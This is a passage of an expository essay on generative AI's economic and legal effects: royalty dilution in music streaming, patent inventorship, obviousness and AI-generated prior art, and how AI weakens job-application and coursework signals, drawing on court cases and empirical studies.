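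No court appears to have decided a case on dilution since *Kadrey*. The next such decision is most likely to come from New York, where authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counted 56 briefs from outside groups, at least 44 of which discuss dilution. The Association of American Publishers warned that publishers risk losing revenue and visibility to AI-generated books based on their own titles. On the other side, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that copyright law gives Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, no right to keep competing romances off the market.

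### Dividing a fixed pool

Music is the clearest test of the theory because streaming services divide money by formula. A service sets aside part of its revenue for rights holders and shares it out according to plays. Suppose the pool is $4 million and listeners play 1 billion songs. Each play earns $0.0040, so a singer with a million plays earns $4,000. If AI-made tracks then add 250 million plays and the pool stays the same, each play earns $0.0032. The singer gets $3,200 for the same million plays, 20% less than before.

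Her percentage loss always equals the AI tracks' share of paid plays, here 250 million out of 1.25 billion. The number of AI tracks doesn't affect her royalties, so a million tracks that nobody plays would cost her nothing.

The result changes if listeners behave differently. If they play AI tracks instead of human ones, total plays stay at 1 billion and the rate stays at $0.0040 per play, but human musicians are paid for only 750 million plays and together earn 25% less. If AI music brings in new subscribers, the pool grows, and a pool of $5 million would bring the singer's earnings back to $4,000.

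### How much AI music do people play?

The French streaming service Deezer's software detected about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and about 75,000 a day in April 2026, when they made up 44% of new uploads. Deezer was the only streaming platform that labelled AI music and published the numbers, according to SoundGuys' *Nearly half of all new music uploaded to Deezer is AI-generated* (2026), so no comparable figures exist for Spotify.

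Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* reports that AI tracks account for 1% to 3% of Deezer's streams. Deezer classed about 85% of those streams as fraudulent, mostly bots playing songs to collect royalties, and didn't pay for them. Real listening to AI tracks is therefore about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. In the example above, the singer would lose at most about $18 of her $4,000.

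The published ranges are too wide to show whether real listening to AI music is growing. In November 2025, AI tracks had about 0.5% of streams on Deezer, which thought up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. If 70% were fraudulent, real listening to AI tracks was roughly 0.15% of all streams. Since then it may have stayed flat or tripled.

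Deezer's figures probably understate what would happen if nobody intervened. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Deezer removed AI tracks from its automated and edited playlists, partly to find out how many people chose such music for themselves. Deezer credits its countermeasures for the low share. A service that recommended AI tracks, perhaps because they were cheaper to license, might get a very different result. The count also leaves out songs that musicians made with some help from AI.

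Each fake play that gets paid takes money from the royalty pool and lowers the rate for other plays, just as a real play does. AI makes this fraud easier by cheaply supplying many songs to spread the plays across. A million bot plays of one song look suspicious, but a thousand plays each of a thousand songs may not. Still, AI tracks account for a minority of fake plays on Deezer. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* puts fraud at 8% of all streams. Fraudulent plays of AI tracks make up between 0.85% and 2.55% of all streams, or roughly a tenth to a third of the fake plays.

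Universal Music, the largest record company, has taken both sides of the question. Its 2024 complaint against Suno, a company whose AI generates songs, predicted that AI tracks would "substantially dilute the royalty pools". In March 2026 its chief digital officer, Michael Nash, told investors that real listening to AI music was under 0.5% and that Universal saw no sign of material dilution. Suno's lawyers read his remarks out in court, and a magistrate judge refused to block their request for the underlying data.

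Nash's figure fits Deezer's, but he had good reason to reassure investors. Universal also owns some of the best-known music, which by Chhabria's reasoning is the least exposed. An unknown songwriter could be suffering more harm than Universal's accounts would show. The court has yet to rule on Suno's fair use defence, and on 30 October 2026 Suno asked it to pause a second suit, over more than 60,000 recordings, until it rules, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

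### Books and pictures

Authors aren't paid for ordinary book sales from a shared pool, so any harm has to come through lost sales and lost attention. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the average book drew fewer ratings as AI-assisted releases multiplied, which is consistent with dilution but doesn't prove it. The average includes the AI-assisted books, so if most of those find few readers, it falls even when no human author loses readers. A lawsuit would need data tracking the same human authors over time, in genres with many AI-made books and in genres with few.

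Chhabria expected the effect to vary by type of book. Readers may not care who wrote a guide to pruning roses, but they buy a memoir because of who wrote it. He expected image generators to badly hurt the market for pictures for much the same reason, but he based this on what the tools can do and cited no sales figures.

### Earlier floods

Slater, who used to run information policy at Google, and Sinnreich argue that people have often predicted this kind of ruin and have usually been wrong. In fifteenth-century Venice the friar Filippo de Strata complained that printers were flooding the market and that "the Italian writer lives like a beast in a stall", but printing enlarged the readership for old and new writers alike. Publishers feared that paperbacks would drive out serious hardback authors, but paperback rights became a second income for authors. In the 1980s the head of the film industry's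 trade body compared the video recorder to a tidal wave, and home video then became a lucrative business for the studios.

These examples are weaker than they look, because the printing press, the paperback and the videotape mainly made it cheaper to copy and distribute existing works. Authors could share in the gains by selling the rights to their works, but they have nothing to sell to someone who publishes an unrelated AI-written novel.

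Recorded music is a closer match, since synthesizers, drum machines and home studios cut the cost of making new songs. By one estimate that Slater and Sinnreich cite, more music now comes out in a day than in all of 1989, yet investors pay high prices for old catalogues. This is good evidence against a general collapse. But those catalogues belong to acts like the Red Hot Chili Peppers, and Chhabria did not think famous artists were at risk.

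Slater and Sinnreich also argue that if AI-made works lack human creativity, human works become rarer and more valuable, and that if people use AI to make works with new ideas, those works are what copyright exists to encourage. Many AI-made books probably fall between these two cases, because a dull but adequate guide to roses can take a sale from a better one when the buyer can't tell them apart before paying.

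The American Federation of Musicians, a union, worried that synthesizers and drum machines would replace its members. Musicians took up the new instruments and industry revenue kept growing, but revenue does not measure how many drummers lost studio work.

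## Can patents work when inventions and disclosures can be generated in bulk?

An earlier AI-generated publication of an idea can prevent an inventor from patenting it, even if she never saw the publication. By contrast, an AI-written novel can take a novelist's readers but does not affect her copyright.

### The bargain and its tests

A patent is a trade between an inventor and the public. The inventor explains how the invention works, and the government lets her stop others from making, using or selling it, normally until 20 years after she applied. She can stop people who later come up with it on their own, which a copyright owner can't do. When the patent expires, anyone may follow the published instructions.

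Patent offices try to grant this right only when an application meets certain conditions. The invention must be novel, meaning that no earlier public source, known as "prior art", disclosed it. Prior art includes articles, websites and products on sale as well as old patents. The invention must not be obvious to a worker with ordinary skill in the field. The application must also be enabling, meaning that it teaches such a worker to make and use the invention. The inventor must be human.

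None of these tests measures effort, but they worked partly because detailed technical documents took effort to write. People seldom wrote one unless they had done something worth describing, so examiners could treat the prior art as a fair record of what people knew.

### Who conceived the molecule?

Stephen Thaler, whose AI-made picture the Copyright Office refused to register, also filed patent applications naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor of a drinks container and a flashing emergency light. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, held that only a natural person can be an inventor.

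In 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) judged how much a person had to contribute to an AI-assisted invention by borrowing the test for human co-inventors, which requires each person's contribution to be significant. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew that approach on 28 November 2025. An AI system isn't a person, so a lone inventor who uses one has no co-inventor to be compared with. The Office now likens AI to laboratory equipment, and the only question is whether the human "conceived" the invention, which means forming a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or a research plan is not enough.

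Suppose a chemist asks a model for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and it returns one structure. She had only a goal before reading the answer, so it is hard to say whether she conceived the molecule or just read about it. If a colleague had handed her the structure, the colleague would be the inventor. On a strict reading of conception, then, the molecule has no inventor and nobody can patent it, while on a loose reading anyone who understands an AI's answer has invented something.

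The guidance leans towards the loose reading but doesn't fully adopt it. Rich and Borella (2025) point out that both versions of the guidance rest on the same court decisions, and compare the change to a sports league telling referees what to watch for. Judges don't have to follow the Office's emphasis. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose an explicit rule. Because human and machine contributions are often impossible to separate, they argue, the person who directs the work and gets the invention working should count as the inventor, even if AI supplied the crucial insight. This would remove the reason to hide AI's part, but it would also favour whoever can afford to run the most searches.

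In practice this test blocks few applications at filing. The Patent Office presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so an applicant who says nothing about AI will rarely face questions. The risk comes later, if she sues and her opponent demands the laboratory records. Until then, a chemist who prompted an AI to produce a molecule is probably better placed than Jason Allen, who prompted one to produce a picture, because the Patent Office compares her AI tool to a microscope while the Copyright Office compares his to a hired draftsman.

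### Ordinary skill with a strong model

The worker in the obviousness test is an imaginary person who has read all the prior art in the field but has only ordinary creativity. Judges set the worker's level of skill case by case, using factors such as the education of real workers and the pace of innovation.

Abbott (2019), a law professor who has also represented Thaler in court, argues in *Everything Is Obvious* that the imaginary worker should have the tools that real workers have. Once researchers in a field routinely use inventive machines, the standard should be a person with such a machine, or the machine alone. As the machines improve, more inventions become obvious, until patents end, "at least as they are now". Abbott does not regard this as a disaster. Written Description (2018), a patent law blog, summarized the reasoning that if common computers can easily reproduce every invention,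 nobody needs the promise of a patent to come up with one.

It is hard to object to assuming that a skilled person uses current tools, since nobody judges an engineering design today by what was obvious to someone with a slide rule. People disagree about how far AI should change the test for obviousness. The USPTO's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that some earlier commenters wanted to treat AI's contributions as automatically obvious, while others thought a machine was irrelevant because the law uses the word "person". The 2025 guidance deals only with inventorship and leaves the question open.

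Villasenor (2024), in *Ten Thousand AI Systems Typing on Keyboards*, replies that the imaginary worker already knows all the prior art, so AI search only brings real workers closer to the legal standard. He adds that it would be unfair to base the standard on tools that few people can afford. He is right about knowledge, but Abbott's machine also combines what it knows, and the imaginary worker was never supposed to be good at that. The second point weakens whenever a strong model becomes available through an ordinary subscription.

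Perritt (2026), in *Flash of Inspiration*, defends patents by separating inventions found by trial and error from those that come from sudden insight. Thomas Edison's teams worked by trial and error, which AI can do tirelessly. Nikola Tesla, in Perritt's telling, thought of the alternating-current motor in a sudden insight. Perritt argues that AI can't have such insights, and that inventions that come from them will therefore stay non-obvious.

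This is a weak foundation because it depends on a permanent limit to what AI can do. It also resembles a test that Congress has rejected. In 1941 the Supreme Court wrote that an invention had to show a "flash of creative genius", but in 1952 Congress provided that the way someone made an invention doesn't count against a patent. Examiners also can't see how an idea arose. Perritt's point about predictability is more useful. An invention is obvious only if a skilled worker would have had a reasonable expectation of success, and a suggestion from a model doesn't always provide one. Obviousness may therefore rule out patents on software and simple mechanical devices, where a quick test shows whether the suggestion works, well before it rules out patents on medicines.

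Abbott also hoped that his standard would be more predictable, since an examiner could ask whether a machine can reproduce the invention. Written Description doubted this. It is unclear whether a claimed hinge is obvious if a model proposes it in 3 of 1,000 attempts. If the model was trained on data from after the application, that data may also describe the hinge. A fair test would need a model whose training stopped before the filing date, and prompts that didn't hint at the answer.

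### Publishing in order to block

The website All Prior Art has been running since at least 2016. Its software recombines text from existing patents into descriptions of supposed new inventions, which it publishes so that nobody can patent them. Its makers admit that "most inventions generated will be nonsensical", but because each idea costs almost nothing to produce, they think a few will count as prior art. Generative AI should produce far more plausible descriptions, some of which will make sense.

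Villasenor describes a more strategic version. American law gives inventors a year after publishing an invention to file for a patent on it, while the publication immediately blocks everyone else from patenting it. A company could publish a vast database, search it for promising entries and file for patents on those within the year. But it would have to claim that someone had conceived these inventions, even though nobody had noticed them until after publication.

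To block a patent, a document must first be public in the legal sense, meaning that an interested, skilled person could find it with reasonable diligence. Villasenor argues that huge machine-made databases fail this test because nobody would know what to type to reach the relevant entry. The Federal Circuit has looked for either an index that a search engine can use or a prominent forum, and he thinks a database of gibberish is neither. He concedes that a publisher could post a table of working search queries next to the database. Better search tools also undermine his argument, since the software that generates the database can also search it.

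The document must also be enabling, but the standard is lower than for a patent application. An applicant has to teach others to make and use everything she claims, while an earlier document blocks her if it enables one example within her claim, even without proof that the example works. Under *Prior Art; General Level of Operability Required* (2024), a section of the USPTO's manual for examiners, the Office presumes that a document is enabling unless the applicant shows otherwise.

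The Federal Circuit's *Agilent Technologies, Inc. v. Synthego Corp.* (2025) shows how much this presumption can matter. Agilent had patented chemically modified guide RNAs, the molecules that steer the gene-editing system CRISPR to its target. A rival found an abandoned application in which another company, Pioneer Hi-Bred, had proposed such modifications in examples that nobody appeared to have carried out. Agilent's lawyer, Mark Lemley, the critic of artificial scarcity, told the court that Pioneer's predictions turned out "one after the other to be wrong or at the very least unproven". Agilent also argued in its brief that the application covered over a quadrillion quadrillion combinations.

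The judges upheld the decision that cancelled Agilent's patents. Pioneer had written out particular sequences with the right modifications in the right places, and chemists had used those modifications in other systems for decades. The number of other combinations did not matter. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 30 March 2026, according to Mealey's *Supreme Court Rejects Cert Bid For CRISPR Patent Validity Ruling* (2026).

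Pioneer's researchers were people working on a real project, but the rule requires neither human researchers nor a real project. Crouch (2025), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot of Prior-Art Enablement*, warns of a prior art full of plausible, untested machine-made claims. Nobody can tell in advance which claims are correct, but someone challenging a patent can later find the one that proved true. But a document that clearly describes a workable idea does teach the public something, and blocking a patent on that idea keeps it free for everyone.

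### One compound among a million

Suppose a company has AI generate a million molecules that might bind to a protein in the brain, and posts the list online. Nobody makes any of them. Four years later a small laboratory that has never seen the list synthesises a molecule, finds that it stops seizures in mice and applies for a patent. The molecule is number 614,207 on the list. (The scale is realistic: in 2023 Google DeepMind released about 380,000 machine-predicted crystal structures.)

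The list is probably public in the legal sense if a chemical database has indexed it by structure, since a chemist can then find the molecule in seconds. If it is an unindexed file on an obscure site, the laboratory can argue that it isn't public.

Whether the laboratory can patent the molecule also depends on whether chemists could have made it before the laboratory filed. If ordinary methods would have worked, the laboratory can't patent the molecule, even though the company never made it and the list contains 999,999 others. If no known method would have worked, the list doesn't destroy novelty, because naming a compound doesn't enable anyone to produce it. The laboratory can then also claim its new method. The laboratory has to prove that no known method would have worked.

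The laboratory can still apply for a patent on using the molecule to treat epilepsy, because a new use for a known substance can be an invention. If the company had labelled every entry "may treat epilepsy", the patent would be harder to get, because a prediction can block a patent even without proof. The laboratory would then cite *Impax*, an earlier case about a patent that covered hundreds or thousands of compounds and several diseases but gave only vague advice on doses. That patent didn't enable a treatment. A million bare predictions are more like the patent in *Impax* than Pioneer's worked-out sequences.

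The list also counts in the obviousness test, where even a non-enabling document can be used. Its length helps the laboratory, because nobody would reasonably expect entry 614,207 to stop seizures. If the model had ranked that molecule third and such rankings were usually right, the treatment might well be obvious. Better predictions would therefore make the list more useful to medicine, but they would also make it harder for whoever tests the molecule to patent the treatment.

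So the laboratory most likely gets a patent on the treatment but not on the molecule. This protection is narrower because a rival could sell the same molecule for another purpose, and doctors could then prescribe it for epilepsy.

### Paying for the trials

Whether that outcome does any harm depends on how much the laboratory still has to spend. Suppose the molecule cost $100 to generate and will need $300 million of trials before regulators approve it. A rival who copies the approved drug avoids nearly all of that cost. Abbott's point that easy inventions need no reward applies only to the $100. Newspapers have a similar problem recovering the cost of reporting under copyright.

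*The Inducement Standard of Patentability*, a Yale Law Journal article, argues that obviousness should be an economic question of whether the invention would have appeared without a patent. This test might protect a molecule that any AI model could list, if nobody would otherwise pay to develop it. But an examiner applying it would have to guess at investors' plans.

Another option is to reward testing directly. American law already does this to some extent. Makers of a new chemical drug get five years in which rivals can't rely on their trial data, and makers of biological drugs get twelve years of protection from copies. These rights don't depend on who thought of the molecule or whether it was on someone's list. Five years may be too short to recover $300 million, but a legislature can lengthen the term. The approach works only where a regulator demands trials. A phone app or a kitchen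 gadget may need little further spending once someone has the idea, and losing patents would do the least harm in those fields.

Another change would be to require inventors to build a working version before they file. Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports on work by Lisa Ouellette, Victoria Fang and a colleague, who raise this as one possible remedy. They expect AI to lead patent offices to grant more patents with poor disclosures and to refuse more good ones because of machine-generated documents. The requirement would restore some of the effort that filing used to take, but it would be hardest on small inventors.

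### No flood in the filings yet

*Robot Inventors, Robot Patents, Robot Examiners, and Robot Patent Prosecutors*, a law review article, predicted that AI could multiply patent applications and let more people file without a skilled lawyer. Easier filing would help inventors who can't afford a lawyer. AI can draft most of an application, as it did for a US patent from September 2025 that Perritt cites.

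The totals don't show a flood.

| Where | Latest count | Change on the year before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World, 2024 | 3.7 million | up 4.9% |
| US Patent Office, 2024 | 603,194 | no figure found |
| European Patent Office, 2025 | 201,974 | up 1.4% |
| International applications, 2025 | about 275,900 | up 0.7% |

The world figure comes from *China Again World's Top Patent Filer* (2025), published by CNIPA, China's patent office. The American figure comes from *Patents highlights*, published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Particle's *EPO Reports Record 2025 Patent Filings as China Climbs to No. 3* relays the European count. International applications, which let an inventor seek protection in many countries through one filing, grew by an average of only 0.1% a year from 2020 to 2025, according to WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026).

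Patent applications worldwide grew in 2024 at the fastest rate since 2018, but the rise was small next to the jump in Amazon's e-book releases. China's office received 49.1% of all applications in 2024, and it had received more than a million a year since 2015, long before chatbots. The US Patent Office had more than 800,000 unexamined applications in early 2025, but that backlog also began to grow before generative AI. Nobody seems to have measured what share of applications in the United States, Europe or China involved AI, and the worldwide count stops at 2024, so it would not show any later surge.

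Fees are probably part of the reason AI has not flooded the US Patent Office with applications. A large company pays about $2,000 to have one application examined, so filing a million would cost $2 billion. Posting a million ideas online costs almost nothing, so a flood of publications is more likely, and filing statistics would miss it. Crouch (2024) asked for empirical evidence of how serious the problem of non-enabling prior art is. There still appears to be no count of applications that examiners have refused because of machine-generated prior art.

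## What do job applications, essays and degrees prove when AI can write?

A company that drafts a patent application with AI still pays the examination fee. Most job applicants pay no fee, so the main burden of applying is the time spent writing, and AI saves most of that time. Whether employers lose anything depends on which people the writing used to deter from applying.

### When an application separates people

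In Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), a signal identifies suitable workers if it is worth sending for them but not for unsuitable workers. Suppose a tailored application takes a suitable worker one hour to write and an unsuitable worker four, because the unsuitable worker first has to find out what the job involves. Employers favour tailored applications, and either worker would spend up to two hours for the better chance of getting the job. The suitable worker therefore writes one, and the unsuitable worker doesn't. An employer who receives a tailored application can conclude that a suitable worker sent it, even if nothing in the text proves it.

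The reward for tailoring an application has to be worth more than the shorter time and less than the longer one. If it were worth only half an hour, nobody would bother, and if it were worth five hours, everybody would. Spence's own example was education. He assumed for the sake of argument that schooling taught nothing useful for work, and showed that employers could still sensibly pay educated people more, as long as less productive people found schooling harder.

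If AI writes the applications with no effort from either worker, both send tailored ones. Employers can't tell the workers apart, so tailoring no longer improves anyone's chances. Unless employers know something else about the applicants, they have to treat both as average.

In practice, AI rarely cuts writing time to zero. If it cuts the time by 90%, the suitable worker needs 6 minutes and the unsuitable worker 24. The suitable worker is still four times as fast, but both now spend far less than the two hours the reward is worth, so both apply. An employer could separate them again by asking for ten times as much writing, which would take them one hour and four hours, but somebody would have to read it all. If AI brings both workers down to 6 minutes, asking for more writing won't separate them.

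Losing a signal also saves people the work of producing it. The suitable worker spent an hour on an application whose main use was to distinguish her from other applicants. If employers can recognise her more easily in another way, the hour she saves is a gain.

### A minute and a half of work

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines whether real applications worked like this, and whether they still do. It uses records from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers around the world apply with an asking price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. The study splits the data at the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

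To measure tailoring, they had a language model compare each proposal with the job post and score it 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the details and understood the aim of the task. The other four were about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The tailoring questions counted double, and a proposal got zero on them if the worker had copied it almost word for word from another application. The total ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the difference between the model's scores and a human reader's was no larger than the difference between two human readers' scores.

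Before ChatGPT, the average proposal scored 5.2. Scoring one standard deviation higher, or about three points, improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as asking for $26 less, when the average asking price was $149. Employers had good reason to care about the score, because the same worker scored higher on proposals she spent longer on, and workers who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

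Most of these workers spent very little time on each proposal. On average, they submitted it a minute and a half after opening the job post. Spence's mechanism can work with so little effort because the reward was small too. With about 29 applicants for each job, a chance at a $100 job may be worth only a dollar or two, so an extra minute matters to someone who applies for dozens. AI could therefore weaken the signal without saving anyone much time.

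In April 2023 Freelancer.com gave many paying members a button that writes a proposal from the job post. By the spring and summer of 2024, proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points, and a proposal one standard deviation better was worth about $15, down from $26 before ChatGPT. Scores had also spread out, so the value of a single point fell more steeply, from about $9 to about $3.

The scores had also stopped predicting which workers would earn five stars, although Galdin and Silbert checked only 1,659 hires and could have missed a weak link. Among proposals written with the button, those that took longer scored lower. Employers were still paying a little for tailoring, though it seemed to give them almost no information.

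### The market without signals

Galdin and Silbert also estimate that without written signals, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a simulation of the market before ChatGPT, not from observed changes in hiring. The simulation assumes that written proposals give employers no information and that everything else stays the same.

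Employers in the simulation have to choose workers by price and by visible facts such as ratings and country. Those facts explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. More able workers also tend to have higher costs, perhaps because they have better offers elsewhere, so they lose out when employers choose by price. Average wages fall by 5%, and workers as a group are 4% worse off. Employers gain less than 1%, because they pay less for weaker workers. The total loss is about 1%, so most of the harm comes from work moving from more able people to less able ones.

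The simulation goes further than the real market, where a better proposal was still worth $15 in 2024. It also infers workers' ability largely from the effort they put into their proposals, so the "ablest" fifth are, almost by definition, the people with the most to lose when proposals stop counting. In the market's records, employers filled a 3% smaller share of jobs after ChatGPT than before, and the completion rate fell by 1%. These small declines are reassuring about the number of matches but not about their quality, and AI may have helped weaker workers with the coding itself.

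### Falling back on reputation

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) shows more clearly how employers responded when proposals became less useful. It covers 5.8 million applications on the same website in the eight months around the button's arrival. Before the button, employers were more likely to contact people who had sent tailored letters. Afterwards that link weakened by 52%, and by about 36% even for letters written without the button, so people who still did their own writing got less credit for it. Employers who had hired before became sceptical faster than newcomers.

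Employers relied more on work history instead. The link between workers' reputation scores and their chance of hearing from an employer grew by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no visible change in wages or in the share of jobs that employers filled and workers completed.

This could be consistent with the simulation, where reputation is a poor guide to ability, because Cui and colleagues counted matches and the simulation is about who gets them. Employers could make just as many hires while choosing slightly less able people. Neither paper can settle whether they do, because completion and star ratings are crude measures of work quality.

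Relying on reputation favours people who already have one. A programmer with no reviews could once win a job with an unusually thoughtful proposal, but that is now harder. Cui and colleagues expect more damage where there are no reviews to rely on, as with first jobs and college admissions. Freelancer.com limits how many applications each member can send. On a site without a limit, employers might receive far more letters as well as less informative ones.

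More than three quarters of the letters made with the button were sent within a minute, but people who had written better letters before it arrived tended to edit the draft for longer. About three extra minutes of editing was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. Workers probably take more care over jobs that suit them, so the editing may be a weaker form of the old signal rather than the cause of the offers.

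### Whose letters improve

AI doesn't always make applicants harder to judge. In an experiment that Columbia Business School summarises, more than 1,100 job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, on subjects they knew well and subjects they didn't. Over 800 evaluators, including experienced hiring managers and investors, judged the pitches. The researchers knew who the experts were, so they could count the evaluators' mistakes.

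*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports that ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%. Pitches got better, but they also became more alike because non-experts gained slightly more than experts. Evaluators responded by asking more often for costlier evidence, such as background checks.

ChatGPT improved the evaluators' judgements of writers from non-English-speaking countries. It helped the experts among these writers more than the non-experts, presumably because awkward English had been hiding what the experts knew. In terms of Spence's model, a suitable engineer who struggles with English might need five hours to write an application that is worth only two hours of her time, so she never sends it. AI removes this extra work, which had nothing to do with her suitability. Its effect depends on whether it helps suitable applicants more than unsuitable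 ones, and that can differ from one group of applicants to another.

Employers may also value parts of a letter that AI does little to improve. For *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues recruited 137 students at two Dutch universities to write cover letters for entry-level posts at four large companies, and gave some of them access to ChatGPT. Recruiters who didn't know about the experiment rated those letters higher, and the weaker applicants gained the most. But the recruiters were no more likely to invite the ChatGPT group to an interview. They cared most about clarity and about why the applicant wanted the job, and ChatGPT mainly improved the standard passages around that explanation. In a second experiment, 401 recruiters did no better than chance at spotting which letters had involved AI.

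The students used GPT-3.5, the free version in spring 2024, and current models write far better. A model still has no access to an applicant's reasons for wanting a job unless she provides them, but it can easily make up plausible ones.

### Homework that teaches less

Coursework, unlike a job application, is practice as well as a test, so AI can damage it in two ways.

The clearest evidence about learning comes from a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students in Türkiye, described in the research review *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026). Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than students without it, but about 17% worse in an exam straight afterwards, which they took without AI. Another group used a version with safeguards that made it act as a tutor. Their practice scores rose even more, and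 they did no worse in the exam than students without access.

In a smaller trial in the same review, students who had studied with ChatGPT got 57.5% of the answers right on a surprise test 45 days later, while those who had used traditional methods got 68.5%. Only 85 of the 120 participants took the test, so the exact gap is uncertain.

Both trials were short. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* mentions a longer study, which followed more than 26,000 pupils in central China for 30 months. Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and they finished in 45 minutes instead of 64, but their exam scores were 20% lower. The strongest pupils lost the most. The study did not assign AI at random, so it is weaker evidence of cause, but its result fits the trial in Türkiye. In both, pupils who used AI did better in practice and worse in the exam,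 so a teacher who relied on homework marks would have misjudged how much they had learned.

### More As, similar averages

If AI does students' homework, grades should rise most in courses where homework counts. Chirikov tested this in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (2026), using 507,076 course enrolments at a large public university in Texas between 2018 and 2025. He measured how much writing and coding each course required from course outlines dated August 2022, just before ChatGPT's release.

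After 2022 the share of A grades in the courses with the most writing and coding rose by 13 percentage points, from roughly 43% to 56%. The rise was larger where homework counted for more of the grade, which suggests AI was doing students' work, because students who had learned more should have improved in supervised exams too. Courses with many oral presentations showed no effect.

By contrast, a University of Michigan study of 138,386 students, *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026), by Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, found no robust effect on grades from the availability of generative AI. In courses that relied on unsupervised work, grades rose slightly or not at all, depending on how long the researchers assumed lenient pandemic grading had lasted. They rule out an average effect above 0.11 points on the four-point American scale.

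The two results are closer than they seem. Chirikov estimated that average grades rose by 0.12 points, because moving 13 students in every 100 from a B to an A raises the average by only 0.13. *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (2026) reports that at an Israeli university, grades in courses that students could do with AI rose by one point out of 100 in 2022–23 and by one and a half the next year. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues argue that changes this small don't yet destroy the value of grades as a signal.

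They are right about the average, but an employer who interviews only A students learns less from an A that goes to 56% of a class than from one that goes to 43%. AI is only the latest cause of rising grades. Chirikov notes that the share of A grades at Harvard rose from 24% in 2005 to 60.2% in 2025, and grades across American universities had been climbing for decades before ChatGPT.

In the Michigan data, students' test scores from before university still predicted their grades as well as they had before ChatGPT, even in courses that relied on unsupervised work. So ChatGPT hasn't obviously disrupted how grades rank students, although a test taken at 17 can't show who learned more at university.

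### Back to the exam room

Teachers may partly explain the Michigan result. The researchers compared outlines of the same courses over time and found that teachers had been moving away from take-home work since its peak during the pandemic, though the typical course still relied on it more than before 2020.

Results can fall sharply when students take exams without AI. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* describes a compulsory university course that replaced a take-home exam allowing AI with a supervised one in 2025, keeping the same content and examiner. The failure rate rose to 18.4%, from 2–6% in the years 2021 to 2024. The Decoder reports that average scores in a Brown University course fell from 96% to 48% when the professor set an exam without AI.

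Some of the difference in these gaps comes from the exam format rather than cheating, since almost anyone does worse without notes and under a time limit. In the course with the higher failure rate, very few students failed the take-home exam even in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The change in format may have revealed students whom the old exam had always let through, as well as some who had learned less because AI was available.

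A supervised written exam takes fairly little extra staff time, since a few people can watch a large room and marking takes about as long as before. Oral exams take much more. The average course in Chirikov's Texas sample had 199 students. At 20 minutes each, oral exams would take one examiner 66 hours, or more than eight working days, and a second examiner to keep the marking fair would double the staff hours. By the second day, students would be telling each other the questions. A seminar of 15 would need only five hours, so oral exams are realistic mainly in small courses or for a sample of students. Software could ask the questions, but someone would still have to check that nobody was feeding the student answers.

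Oral and other supervised exams also have drawbacks for students. Oral exams are harder for people who are anxious or speak the language less well, and AI can't help them there as it helped the foreign experts with their pitches. Supervised exams of any kind leave little room for work that takes weeks. A history student can't search an archive in three hours, and a teacher who replaces the research paper with an exam will no longer see whether students can do research.

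Professional licences are less exposed to AI because many of them never relied on take-home writing. American lawyers usually have to pass a supervised bar exam, and doctors take supervised exams and then train for years under senior doctors. Chatbots can pass the same exams, but candidates have to leave their phones outside. The parts of licensing that work like coursework, such as online refresher courses and written logs of experience, are more vulnerable. Since 2024 Oregon has let some law graduates qualify with a portfolio of legal work done under a supervising lawyer instead of the bar exam, and the portfolio's reliability depends on how closely that lawyer watches. There seem to be no published measurements yet of whether AI has changed who gets a licence.

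One reason for professionals to prove what they can do alone, even if they will use AI every day at work, is that they have to notice its mistakes. A pharmacist who has never learned the safe doses is unlikely to question a dangerous one on the screen. The case for testing people without AI is weaker in jobs where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see.

### Why a degree lasts longer than an essay

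An essay is a single piece of work that a student may have done unobserved, and AI can produce one for almost nothing. A degree combines the judgement of dozens of teachers over several years, some of whom watched the student work in laboratories, seminars and exam rooms, which AI can't attend in the student's place.

How well this protects a degree depends on how much of the mark comes from supervised work. Suppose a student needs 60 to pass, and gets 95 for homework done with AI and 45 in supervised exams. She passes with 65 if homework counts for 40% of the mark, but fails with 55 if it counts for 20%. A degree requires about 40 courses, so a modest number of strict ones may be enough to stop her if she can't avoid them. The protection is much weaker at a university where students can choose to take nothing but courses with take-home work.

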